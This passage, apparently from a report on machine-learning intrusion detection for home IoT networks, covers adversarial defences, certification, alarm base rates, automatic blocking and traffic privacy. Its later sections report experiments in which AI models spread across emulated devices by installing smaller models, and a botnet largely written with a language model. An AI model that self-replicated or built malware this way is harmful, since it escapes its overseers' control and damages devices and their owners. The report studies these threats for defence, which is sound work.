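DYNAMITE and SAGE choose one defence for each flow instead of taking a vote. Both systems train a set of defences and make altered copies of the test flows. They run every defence on some of these copies, record which does best on each flow, and train a selector to predict the best defence from the flow's features. DYNAMITE uses nine defences, six attacks and an XGBoost selector. SAGE uses ten defences and nine attacks. Because labelling a flow with its best defence means running all ten, SAGE also uses active learning to pick the most informative flows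 to label. On WUSTL-IIoT, the best results came from labelling only 1% of the available examples.

On DYNAMITE's two datasets, average F1 rose from 69.6% with the best single defence to 77.5%, and from 58.5% to 66.7%. These are SAGE's averages over nine attacks:

| Dataset | No defence | Best single defence | SAGE | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 35.8% | 76.2% | 85.0% | 93.4% |
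| WUSTL-IIoT | 30.2% | 59.5% | 61.4% | 83.3% |
| X-IIoTID | 18.0% | 80.3% | 84.9% | 95.9% |
| Edge-IIoTset | 70.6% | 79.7% | 82.6% | 86.5% |

SAGE's abstract claims an average improvement of 201% over the best existing defences. This figure comes from the WUSTL-IIoT dataset, where the average F1 rose by only two points. It is the mean of the percentage gains for each attack, and it is dominated by DeepFool, against which F1 rose from 2.1% to 40.5%, a gain of 1,800%. Against five of the nine attacks, SAGE did worse than TRADES alone. The abstract also gives a gap of 3.8% from the ideal choice of defence, but this is the smallest gap across four datasets, and on WUSTL-IIoT the gap is 22 points. DYNAMITE's reported gain of 65.8% is calculated in the same way as SAGE's 201%.

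The scores have problems. SAGE's score is an average of the chosen defences' F1 scores, weighted by how many flows each defence received, which isn't the F1 score of the whole system. Against one attack, a simpler selector in the same comparison scored 99.59%, while the best choice in hindsight, which should have been the upper limit, scored 99.51%. As the papers describe the split, the selectors were also trained on flows altered with ε = 0.1 and tested on the same flows altered with other values of ε, so a selector could have done well partly by memorising the flows.

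Removing an attack from the selector's training data is a better test. When Chen and colleagues withheld DeepFool, SAGE's F1 against it on WUSTL-IIoT fell from 36% to 1%. When they withheld CaFA, an attack designed for tables of data, its F1 against that attack on Edge-IIoTset fell from 71% to 31%. They emphasise that the average over all attacks hardly changed, but the worst score matters more because an intruder needs only one attack that works.

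### Attackers who know the defence

All of these defences could look stronger than they are if the test uses an attack designed for an undefended model. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Raj and colleagues point out that many defences have failed under such attacks, and that claims of robustness often reflect weak tests.

If a defence rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1, a very small change usually has no effect on the output, so the slope of the loss is zero. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of that slope, which is also zero, and so leaves the flow unchanged. The defence then appears perfect, although an attacker can still succeed by moving a value from 0.50 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. An adaptive attacker would ignore the rounding when computing the slopes and apply it again when checking the result. If a defence adds random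 noise, the attacker can average the slopes over many noisy copies of the input.

A separate detector requires the attacker to satisfy two conditions at once. Against the fingerprint system, the attacker could maximise

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · s(x + δ),

where s is the autoencoder's reconstruction error and λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding it. The published results suggest that this is worth trying. PGD is usually a stronger attack on a classifier than FGSM, yet the detector missed no PGD examples and 52 FGSM ones. PGD may have pushed the flows so far that their fingerprints became conspicuous, in which case an attacker who knew about the detector would stop sooner.

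An attacker can also target the selector by trying to steer a flow to the defence least able to handle it. Neither DYNAMITE nor SAGE reports a test of this. Both ran all the defences on the same altered copies of the data, so the attacks did not adapt to each defence. This might explain why adding random noise to the training data was the best single defence on two of SAGE's four datasets, ahead of every form of adversarial training. Random noise rarely matches the most damaging change to an input, so this ranking might change if the attacker attacked each model directly. SAGE's nine attacks are also effectively eight, since the scores for PGD and a similar attack called BIM are identical on all four datasets.

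| Defence | Source of the altered test flows | Did the attacker adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with FGSM training, Gurung and colleagues | FGSM, with no explanation of the gradients | Not reported |
| Tree models with constrained examples, Vitorino and colleagues | Repeated queries to each trained model | Partly |
| Fingerprint detector | FGSM, PGD and DeepFool against the classifier | No, the attacker ignored the detector |
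| DYNAMITE and SAGE | One set of altered copies for all defences | No, nobody attacked the selector |

Vitorino and colleagues come closest to the standard because they repeated the attack against the retrained models. But they used the same method to generate the training and test examples. A stricter test would use a different method that follows the same rules about valid traffic.

An adaptive test can prove that a defence is insecure by breaking it, but cannot prove that it is secure, because a cleverer attacker may still succeed.

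### Guarantees from random noise

Certified robustness methods try to prove that no change to an input below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. Randomised smoothing, the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and takes the most common answer.

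Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The winner can't change if the straight-line length of the attacker's change is less than

R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

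The guarantee holds because the noise distributions around two nearby inputs largely overlap, so the classifier's answers can't differ much on average. If the top answer has probability 0.9, moving the input by a distance r can lower that to Φ(1.28 − r/σ) at worst. With σ = 0.5, this bound reaches 0.5 at r = 0.64, beyond which the other answer could become more likely.

The system has to estimate p_A from the votes. If all 200 copies agree, the estimate only guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that p_A is above 0.966. With σ = 0.25, this gives a certified radius of 0.46, the largest any flow can get with 200 copies. More copies or more noise would raise this limit, but more noise also makes the copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% for changes shorter than about 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from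 0 to 1.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to detectors built on language models. It tests the certificates on flows altered with projected gradient descent (PGD) to fool an XGBoost substitute. PGD needs gradients, which tree models lack, so the attack requires some workaround. The detector resisted the attacks more often than the certificates guaranteed, in one case by 30 percentage points.

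Different denominators exaggerate the gap between measured robustness and certified accuracy. Suppose a detector classifies 80 of 100 flows correctly and certifies 66 of those, and an attack then fools it on 4 of the 80. Its measured robustness is 76/80, or 95%, while its certified accuracy is 66/100, or 66%. Over all 100 flows, the difference is ten points (76% versus 66%). The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and present the test as a consistency check. Because the attack came from a substitute model, a stronger attack might have reduced the gap.

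### What a radius means for traffic

A certificate is only useful if it covers changes that an attacker would want to make. Suppose the features are measured in standard deviations, and the number of addresses a camera contacts per minute has a standard deviation of 47, as in the earlier example of a 20-minute attack. A radius of 0.64 then covers a change of 30 addresses per minute if no other feature changes. If the hijacked camera slowed its search from 120 addresses a minute to 90, the detector would certainly still flag it. But the camera in that example slowed to 10, a change more than three times as large as the certificate covers.

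The radius also applies to the combined change across all features. An attacker who changes 30 features equally leaves the certified region once each has moved by more than 0.64/√30, or 0.12 standard deviations. Like a fixed ε, the radius covers some impossible flows and excludes some possible attacks. A certificate stated in packets added or seconds of delay would be easier for an operator to use.

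Some metrics described as certified offer no guarantee. Raj and colleagues list a "CLEVER score" among their certified metrics, but calculate it as the average distance between 100 flows of the same class. A class can be widely spread and still overlap with another, so a high score doesn't show that its flows are hard to misclassify.

### Scores that mean what they claim

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of attacks, so that 80% of flows with a score of 0.8 are attacks. An engineer can check this by grouping flows with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of attacks. The expected calibration error is the average difference between the two, weighted by group size. If half the flows have an average score of 0.9 and 70% of them are attacks, and the other half have an average score of 0.1 and 10% of them are attacks, the error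 is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

A detector that is well calibrated on a laboratory dataset may not be well calibrated in a home. Suppose half the flows in the dataset are attacks, and the detector gives a flow a score of 0.9, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that it is an attack. On a network where 1% of flows are attacks, the same evidence gives odds of 9 × (1/99), or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. An owner who reads the score as a 90% chance of an attack will greatly overestimate the risk.

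Calibrated scores let a system abstain, or give no answer, when it is unsure. A smoothed classifier can abstain when the vote is too close. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* counts these abstentions as failures in its certified accuracy. This is strict but sensible, because a detector could otherwise look perfect by abstaining on every difficult flow.

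Abstaining makes evasion harder but does not prevent it. If the three-feature detector abstains on scores between −0.2 and 0.2, an attacker who starts at 0.3 has to get below −0.2 to pass as normal. Each feature must then change by 0.143 instead of 0.086. An attacker may also want the detector to abstain, because a device that produces thousands of doubtful flows can exhaust the people who have to check them.

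Someone or something still has to handle the flows on which a detector abstains. If it abstains on 2% of 10,000 flows a day and each takes five minutes to check, that is nearly 17 hours of work a day. A company might employ analysts for this, but a household can't, so its router needs a fallback rule. For a camera, the router could allow connections to the manufacturer's servers and block the rest until the owner responds. For medical equipment such as a glucose monitor, it would be safer to keep the connection open and record the traffic than to block it. Somebody has to write these rules in advance for each kind of device.

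### Costs on small devices

Adversarial training usually leaves the finished model the same size, so the extra computation is done on the computer that trains it. The other defences add computation for every flow. Smoothing with 200 copies takes 200 times the computation of a single prediction. A fingerprint detector must compute the SHAP values and run a second network. A selector also needs storage for every defence it might choose.

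*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) gives a typical microcontroller as having up to 384 kilobytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of storage. Raj's six-layer network has about 340,000 weights, which take up 1.4 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each. One such network fits in storage, but ten would need about 14 megabytes. If the chip managed 100 million multiplications a second, a single prediction would take about 3 milliseconds and a smoothed one with 200 copies about 0.7 seconds. (These are estimates from the number of weights, not measurements.)

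The studies of IoT defences described above report no measurements on such hardware. The fingerprint detector ran on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor, although its paper calls the method suitable for devices with limited resources. DYNAMITE and SAGE ran on a server with a more powerful A100. SAGE's reported time of about 1 millisecond per flow seems to cover only the choice of a defence. A single defence took about 2.2 milliseconds and trying all of them took about 25, so choosing one and running it would probably take about 3. None of the three papers reports energy use.

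Engineers often make a model fit on a small device by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight, Raj's network would need 0.34 megabytes instead of 1.4. *David and Goliath* (2024) describes the effect of quantisation on accuracy as negligible and the gain in speed as tremendous. The study tested three quantised networks for small devices with ten attacks and six defences.

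Quantisation might help against some attacks. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites work by Costa and colleagues, apparently the same study, in which 8-bit networks resisted some evasion attacks better than the full-precision versions. But the paper criticises those tests for reusing existing attacks without considering weaknesses specific to the hardware. Quantisation rounds values, so part of the benefit may come from disrupting the attacker's gradients, as can happen with feature squeezing.

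*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) found that adversarially trained networks are vulnerable to the errors that quantisation introduces, and concluded that adversarial training can't be applied directly to quantised models. A small margin could explain this. If training leaves an altered attack with a score of 0.05, just above the alarm threshold of zero, rounding the weights can easily shift the score by more than that. A manufacturer that ships an 8-bit model therefore has to run the attack against that model rather than the full-precision version.

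## Automatic responses and who bears the errors

When a detector raises an alarm, a home router can message the owner and wait for an answer, or it can cut off the suspicious device immediately. Waiting lets the owner catch the detector's mistakes, but some attacks finish before anyone could read the message.

### Attacks that end in seconds

The machines that flood a target in a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack often form a botnet, a group of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* (Paganini, 2026) describes a 35-second attack from two IoT botnets, Aisuru and KimWolf, that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second. If two million devices had taken part equally, each would have sent about 16 megabits per second, which many home connections can support.

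According to the US Justice Department (2026), Aisuru, KimWolf and two other botnets had infected more than three million devices by March 2026. Court documents allege that Aisuru alone issued more than 200,000 attack commands.

Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters traffic for more than 20% of the web, counted 18.2 million attacks on its network between July and September 2026, excluding floods of web requests. That is about 8,200 an hour, and 96% of them ended in under ten minutes. If an analyst spent five minutes on each attack, Cloudflare would need nearly 700 analysts working at all times. This is why its systems act without human intervention.

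Cloudflare sells this service, and its report gives no figure for legitimate traffic the systems blocked by mistake. Some attacks also leave people plenty of time to intervene. The longest sustained attack from Mirai malware that quarter lasted almost 50 hours.

Police action can reduce the number of attacks, but probably not enough to make automatic filtering unnecessary. Attacks above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third, which Cloudflare tentatively links to the dismantling of the four botnets. But the timing doesn't fit well. The authorities acted early in the year, and such attacks then rose about sixfold from the first quarter to the second, according to Cloudflare's report for the first half of 2026. Part of the explanation may be that attackers moved from botnet floods to bouncing traffic off other people's servers.

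### Malware written with AI

AI may also make botnets easier to build. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed the source code of TuxBot, a botnet kit whose developer used a large language model to write much of it. The developer left the model's working notes in the files, including "Wait, where is the command?" About 60 files began with a warning that the code was for education and authorised research only.

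TuxBot can infect devices with 17 types of processor and try 1,496 combinations of username and password. Unit 42 estimates that about 70% of the recovered version works, and most of the failures are in the more ambitious features. One set of 16 programs for breaking into devices is complete, but nothing in the code runs it. The bot rejects a second set because the file has the wrong marker, and a third doesn't decrypt correctly because the developer changed an encryption key in only one of two places. When an operator orders a flood of web requests, the bot sends a simpler kind of flood instead.

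Unit 42 blames most of these faults on the language model, although by its own account the developer caused the key error. Its researchers repaired several features with a few prompts to a language model, so TuxBot's operator could probably do the same. Six new samples appeared in April 2026. Unit 42 infers from them that a repaired version probably exists, but it hasn't found one.

The recovered version spreads mainly by guessing passwords, as Mirai did a decade ago. AI seems to have made this botnet easier to build, but the analysis contains no evidence that its attacks are faster. The argument for automatic responses therefore still depends mostly on ordinary flooding attacks.

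### A forecast about self-replicating models

On 12 October 2026, the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a more dramatic warning. It concerns malware that would carry a small AI model from device to device, together with the software to run it, and use the model to work out how to take over unfamiliar equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the main experiments:

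| Experiment | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, set up the software to run a model on different hardware | Worked on 8 of 9 types | The model did not spread |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B ran across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each | 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second | Extremely slow |
| GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, spread through 8 emulated Android devices | Reached all 8 in four trials and 7 in a fifth | GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model |

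In the last experiment, every device had a debugging port that anyone could use without a password. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual tasks but couldn't reliably complete the whole process.

Anthropic extrapolated from the historical rate of improvement on a general index of AI capability and projected that small models could replicate by themselves by the end of 2026. This forecast depends on that trend continuing. In these experiments, no small model copied itself across real consumer devices.

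Outside experts disagree about how seriously to take self-replicating AI. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, who runs a company that tests AI models, says he would have guessed the middle of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, also expects self-replicating models, but he calls Anthropic's framing "somewhat of a misnomer" because the full model doesn't copy itself onto each device. He thinks AI will mainly change how much work attackers and defenders have to do.

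Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw some "vendor exaggeration" (Global News, *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, 2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said nobody yet knows how likely the scenario is (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026).

Even if the forecast is right, it adds little to the case for instant responses. Anthropic estimates that a small model running on the cheap TV boxes would take 28 to 51 hours to set up the software on a new device. It would also generate a lot of network traffic, so a person would have a warning and time to investigate. Malware that ran conventional code for speed and used a model only on unfamiliar devices would be more worrying.

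### 99 attacks among 10,098 alarms

A fast response does more harm than good if most alarms are false and each one disconnects somebody. Suppose a company's network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector finds 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal flows. It raises 99 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are correct.

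The general formula is

P(attack | alarm) = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)],

where p is the share of flows that are attacks (the base rate), r is the recall and f is the share of normal flows that the detector flags. Perfect recall would add only one true alarm a day. To make half the alarms right, an engineer would have to reduce f from 1% to about 0.01%, a hundredfold improvement.

Checking one day's alarms at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. An analyst can check 96 in an eight-hour day and would find about one of the 99 attacks by choosing alarms at random. Starting with the highest-scoring alarms should work better, unless the attackers know how to keep their scores low.

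An analyst who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99% of the time. A manager would therefore find it hard to notice this carelessness until someone discovered a break-in.

Analysts can save time by grouping alarms. If 6,000 of the false alarms come from cameras that received the same firmware update, one investigation could explain them all. But a rule that silences alarms from those cameras would also hide a real attack on any of them.

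A second detector can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 98 of the 99 true alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so about half of the confirmed alarms would be true. But as with ensembles, the two detectors may make the same errors. For example, the same unusual device could set off both every day.

The base rate is much higher during a flood. If half the flows reaching a server belong to an attack, 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Automatic action is therefore easiest to justify for floods, where most alarms are correct and speed matters most. It is much harder to justify for a home router that looks for rare intrusions.

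### When to block

Let p now be the probability that a particular device is under an attacker's control, given all the evidence. C_block is the cost of wrongly cutting the device off, and C_miss is the cost of leaving a hijacked one connected. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_block, because it does harm only if the device is innocent. Leaving the device connected has an expected cost of pC_miss. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

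pC_miss > (1 − p)C_block, which means p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

Suppose that wrongly blocking a camera costs 1 and missing an attack on it costs 9. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. For a medical monitor, the costs might be 90 and 10, because a wrong block could hide a dangerous reading, and the threshold is 0.9. The same evidence can therefore justify cutting off the camera but not the monitor. (All these costs are invented.)

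When the company's detector raises an alarm, the probability of an attack is only about 1%, which is too low to justify blocking even the camera. A missed attack would have to do 101 times as much harm as a wrong block before a single alarm justified blocking. The probability also has to be accurate for the particular network. If a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 8%, as in the earlier calibration example, a router that treated the score as a 90% probability would disconnect the camera when it should leave it connected.

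A milder response can be better than either blocking the camera or doing nothing. Suppose the router limits the camera to its manufacturer's servers, which causes 0.2 units of harm if the camera has not been hijacked and leaves 2 units if it has. If p is the probability that the camera has been hijacked, the expected harm is 0.2(1 − p) + 2p, which is the lowest of the three options for any p between about 3% and 29%. At 10%, the expected harm is 0.38 with the restriction, compared with 0.9 for either blocking or doing nothing.

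A short block also requires less evidence than a long one. Suppose the harm of 90 assigned to blocking the monitor is for eight hours overnight and is proportional to time. A ten-minute block then does about 1.9 of harm, and if ten minutes is enough to stop the attack, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.16. Most of the floods that Cloudflare recorded ended within ten minutes. However, the harm may not be proportional to time, because a patient's blood sugar could drop dangerously during those ten minutes. Repeated short blocks could also add up to a long one.

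### Who sets the costs

The threshold depends on whose costs the formula includes. A hijacked camera may hardly affect its owner while helping to flood a stranger's business with traffic, and the Justice Department says some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars. If the owner counts only harm to the household and sets both costs at 1, the camera's threshold is 0.5. Including harm to strangers might raise C_miss to 9, which would lower the threshold to 0.1.

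Most homes will probably use the default threshold chosen by the manufacturer, internet provider or security company. A company worried about bad publicity from botnets might set it low, while one that pays for a customer helpline might set it high. In either case, a missed glucose alert could harm the patient rather than the company.

Internet providers can also restrict a whole household. Anthropic suggests they notify customers who have infected devices and then limit their internet access to a short list of safe websites. Engadget reports this worked well against Mirai. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 1% of whom have an infected device, and its test has the same error rates as the company's detector. The provider would restrict 9,900 infected homes and 9,900 clean ones. In either kind of home, a glucose monitor could lose its connection because the provider suspects a camera,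 unless the monitor's servers are on the list.

Even blocking a plain list of bad addresses can harm bystanders. Unit 42's list of addresses connected with TuxBot includes one that used to distribute malware but now serves software from Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment. Unit 42 warns that blocking it would affect legitimate services. A router that imported the list without this warning and blocked every address could cut its owner off from that software.

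The person who pays for the internet connection may not be the patient, and tenants, children and carers may never see the router's settings. Before choosing the defaults, manufacturers could ask patients and carers how losing the connection would affect them. Router setup could also include a prompt to list the devices that must stay online. Attackers would then have a good reason to hijack or imitate a listed device, so these devices would still need monitoring even if the router doesn't block them.

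### Who gets more of the errors

A low overall error rate can hide a high rate for a few people. Suppose a detector serves 1,000 homes, each with 1,000 normal flows a day. It wrongly flags 0.5% of these flows in 950 ordinary homes and 10.5% in 50 unusual ones. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%, but an ordinary home gets 5 false alarms a day and an unusual one gets 105.

The evidence for such differences in real homes is mostly indirect:

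| Group | Measured | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of cheap or old devices | Most manufacturers' web pages that FTC staff checked did not say how long updates would last | Detectors raise more false alarms for old devices because training data contain few of them |
| Unusual households | Some robust training methods exclude honest devices with rare data | The resulting detector treats these households' normal traffic as an attack |
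| Patients | Poisoned data greatly changed the doses that a model recommended | Detectors wrongly cut off medical devices more often than others |

The FTC finding is about what manufacturers disclose, and doesn't show that old devices cause more alarms. Research on robust training supports the concern about unusual homes, but much of it uses images instead of home traffic. Zhao and colleagues' results are more relevant, since a detector trained on a company network was much worse at separating smart-home attacks from normal traffic. However, the researchers compared whole networks, not false alarms between households.

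The dosage result comes from a study cited in Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi's *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019). Attackers who corrupted 8% of the training data could change the doses by about 75% for half of the patients. The study shows how serious an error in a medical model could be, but it doesn't measure how often an intrusion detector wrongly flags a patient's monitor as hijacked.

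Patients would still bear more of the harm if every device had the same rate of false blocks. If a router wrongly blocks a camera and a glucose monitor once a year each, the monitor's error is 90 times as costly, based on the costs used above.

A security company could show these differences by publishing the number of wrongful blocks by type and age of device. It would need many observations for rare equipment. If a trial recorded no wrongful blocks in 200 days of use by patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5% a day, or about five a year for each patient.

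### Reliance instead of trust

Taddeo and colleagues argue that people should use AI for cybersecurity but not trust it. By trust they mean delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done. They distinguish this from reliance, in which the person delegating keeps some control, including the power to stop the system.

Taddeo and colleagues argue that trust in learning systems for security is unwarranted. On their account, someone who delegates a task must estimate how likely the system is to behave as expected, based partly on its record, and how much damage would follow if it didn't. Trust is unjustified if that probability is too low or nobody can assess it. A learning system's past behaviour is little evidence of how it will handle a new attack, and a system with a good record may still contain a hidden trigger that no one has used yet. Engineers also cannot test every possible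 input.

Control is still necessary even though people trust plenty of things they can't fully test, including other people. A security guard with a clean record may have taken a bribe, but that guard affects one building, whereas the same faulty model may run in a million routers.

Taddeo and colleagues propose three requirements for AI that protects critical national infrastructure. Suppliers should develop the models and manage the training data in house, use adversarial training, and constantly monitor the system by comparing it with a clone kept in a controlled environment. Regular simulated attacks on the clone establish how the system should behave, and an alert is triggered if the behaviour of the two differs by more than a set threshold.

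The clone can detect some failures but not others. The table assumes that engineers send both systems the same traffic:

| What goes wrong | Does the deployed system differ from its clone? |
|---|---|
| An attacker changes the deployed model after engineers made the clone | Yes, if the traffic reveals the change |
| The model already had a hidden trigger before the cloning | No, both copies have it |
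| An adversarial example fools the model | No, both copies make the same mistake |
| The deployed model keeps learning from local traffic | Probably, even without an attack |

In-house development is meant to prevent the second failure and adversarial training to reduce the third, so the requirements work better together than separately. Simulated attacks on the clone may also expose weaknesses that both copies share. The last row casts doubt on the suggestion that a threshold of zero could work for systems that meet the first two requirements. If the two copies disagreed on only 0.1% of a million flows a day, they would trigger 1,000 daily alerts. A fixed model would avoid most of these alerts, but it would stop adapting to changes in the network.

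The paper concedes that these measures may be too expensive for ordinary commercial products, and that smaller companies might adopt only some of them. A maker of $50 cameras is unlikely to run a clone for every home. It could run one for each firmware version, but then the comparison would miss tampering with a single camera.

### Supervision at machine speed

If an attack lasts 35 seconds, an analyst who spends five minutes investigating would approve the response too late, and approving whatever the software proposed without investigating would add nothing. But reliance, as Taddeo and colleagues define it, doesn't require a person to approve every action. People can decide beforehand what the software may do, check its decisions afterwards and switch it off if necessary.

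For the camera, the owner or manufacturer might allow an automatic ten-minute restriction and require a person to approve anything longer. They might rule out automatic blocks for the glucose monitor. The router's software should enforce these limits separately from the learned model, so that a mistake by the model can't change them. The software should also lift restrictions automatically when they expire, because a sleeping owner won't reverse a bad one.

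An auditor who reviews a random sample of automatic blocks can easily miss rare devices. If medical monitors account for 1% of blocks, a random sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including one. The auditor should therefore sample each type of device separately and examine every block on medical equipment. The auditor also needs to check some of the traffic that the detector allowed, because reviewing only blocks can't reveal missed attacks.

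Switching the system off is a poor safeguard if nothing replaces it. An attacker might provoke false alarms until the operator disables the detector, and then start the real attack. A company needs a simpler fallback, such as fixed limits on how much traffic each device can send, and someone with the authority to activate it at night. Households rarely have such a person, so the internet provider or manufacturer would have to supply one, and a phone number for patients to call when the router cuts off the wrong device.

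## What security monitoring reveals about people

A router that must never cut off a glucose monitor has to identify it, so anyone who can read the router's records can learn that the home contains one. Apthorpe, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *Spying on the Smart Home*, point out that owning such a monitor effectively reveals a diabetes diagnosis. That inference can be wrong, because some people without diabetes also wear them. Encryption doesn't prevent this inference, because the packet counts, sizes and timing that intrusion detectors rely on remain visible.

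### Bedtimes from encrypted traffic

Apthorpe and colleagues showed how an observer can infer a person's habits from encrypted traffic in two steps. The first is to identify the devices present. Most devices look up the names of their manufacturer's servers, and these lookups alone identified four of the seven devices in a laboratory home. The average and spread of traffic volume also distinguished six devices with over 95% accuracy.

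The second step is to look for changes in each device's traffic. A smart plug can do little except switch on and off, so a burst of packets has few possible causes. Traffic from a sleep monitor peaked when its user went to bed at 12:30 am, got up briefly at 6:30 and rose at 9:15. A security camera sent more data whenever it detected movement, so an observer could tell whether anyone was moving around the house.

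Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, tried something similar in a real five-room flat with the residents' consent. For three weeks they used three Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) to record wireless traffic without decrypting it. They then plotted the traffic and looked for patterns without using machine learning. The plots showed when the resident worked, watched television and was regularly out.

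One evening, two unfamiliar phones joined the network at 21:00 and 22:00, revealing that two guests had arrived. All the phones became inactive at about 2:00, but one guest's phone became active again at 4:00, and the researchers inferred that the guest had woken up. This inference is weaker than the one about the arrivals, because a phone can download an update while its owner sleeps.

The paper presents the eavesdropper as a nosy neighbour, but the eavesdropping computers were in the flat's living room, and thicker walls might have weakened the signals. The method also couldn't detect whether the light bulbs were on. The resident's phone revealed more than any smart appliance, so a home with no IoT devices would still be vulnerable to this kind of eavesdropping.

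Network traffic can reveal both that someone has a medical device and when they use it. In *Cleartext Data Transmissions in Consumer IoT Medical Devices*, Wood, Apthorpe and Feamster (2017) could tell when and how often someone used a blood pressure monitor because it requested an unencrypted stock photo after each reading. The photo showed a person using the same product, and the app never displayed it.

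In *Every Byte Matters* (2021), Barman, Dumur and colleagues trained a classifier on encrypted Bluetooth traffic between a smartwatch and a phone to distinguish six actions in a diabetes app, such as recording carbohydrates or an insulin dose. Overall accuracy was 70%, compared with 17% for guessing, but the classifier recognised insulin entries with 90% precision and 95% recall. These results probably overstate the danger, because software pressed the buttons with identical timing on every run and the open app was already known.

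These experiments concern eavesdroppers, but a security system on the router has a better view than any of them:

| Observer | What encryption leaves visible |
|---|---|
| Neighbour with a radio receiver | Size and timing of each device's packets, often its manufacturer, and its signal strength |
| Internet provider outside the home | Total traffic, the servers contacted and often their names |
| Detector on the home router | Each device's traffic separately, the servers it contacts and its signal strength |

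Even with its limited view, a provider can detect IoT devices in millions of homes. *A Haystack Full of Needles* (2020) reports that a sparse sample of a large provider's flow records was enough to find at least one of 56 IoT products on 20% of 15 million subscriber lines. The method worked even when the devices were idle. A provider could warn the owners of a vulnerable camera this way. It could probably also list the homes that have a particular medical device, since Mashnoor and Charyyev (2024), in *Network Traffic Analysis of Medical Devices*, found distinctive traffic from all eight devices they tested.

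### Hiding traffic from outsiders

A virtual private network (VPN) combines all of a home's traffic into one encrypted stream, which makes the devices harder to tell apart. Apthorpe and colleagues found three cases where this protection fails: the home has only one device, its devices are active at different times, or a camera sends so much data that the other devices' traffic is negligible.

Traffic shaping is more reliable. The router sends packets of a fixed size at a fixed rate, delaying real ones when there are too many and adding fake ones when there are too few. The stream then looks the same whether the household is asleep, awake or away. This required at most 7.5 kilobytes of fake traffic per second, or about 19 gigabytes a month, in a home without audio or video devices, and up to 40 kilobytes per second in homes with them. Barman and colleagues found that padding, delays and fake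 traffic did not protect wearables well enough, and the extra transmissions also drain a wearable's battery.

Traffic shaping hides a home's activity from its internet provider, and also from any detector the provider runs to find hijacked cameras. A detector on the router can still work, because the router shapes traffic only as it leaves the home.

### More data or less

Detectors usually work better with detailed data collected over a long period. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) distinguished between 45 Raspberry Pis running identical software with an average F1 score of 0.96. This method could expose an impostor that copies a trusted device's name and address, but it requires closely monitoring how each processor and memory chip performs.

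Older records matter when an attack is slow. If a hijacked camera tries one new address a day, a week of router records contains only seven attempts, while 90 days of records would contain 90.

Privacy law, by contrast, limits data collection and storage. *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics* (Flechais and Chalhoub, 2023) lists data minimisation and storage limitation among the principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Roughly, an organisation should collect no more personal data than its purpose requires and keep it no longer than necessary.

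Better design can remove some of the conflict. The two-feature detector needs only the number of addresses the camera contacted and the share that replied, not the addresses themselves. The router could calculate these two numbers every minute, delete the packets and keep only the numbers from unusual minutes. However, an investigator would then have little to examine after a break-in. The router would also still have to store old addresses to detect the slow search, because otherwise it couldn't tell which ones were new.

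Manufacturers can help by sending less data. Barman and colleagues found that very small exchanges were hard to recognise, and that sending data in bulk, for example once a day at midnight, would also hinder an eavesdropper. A daily transfer would suit a step counter but not a low-glucose warning, which must be sent promptly.

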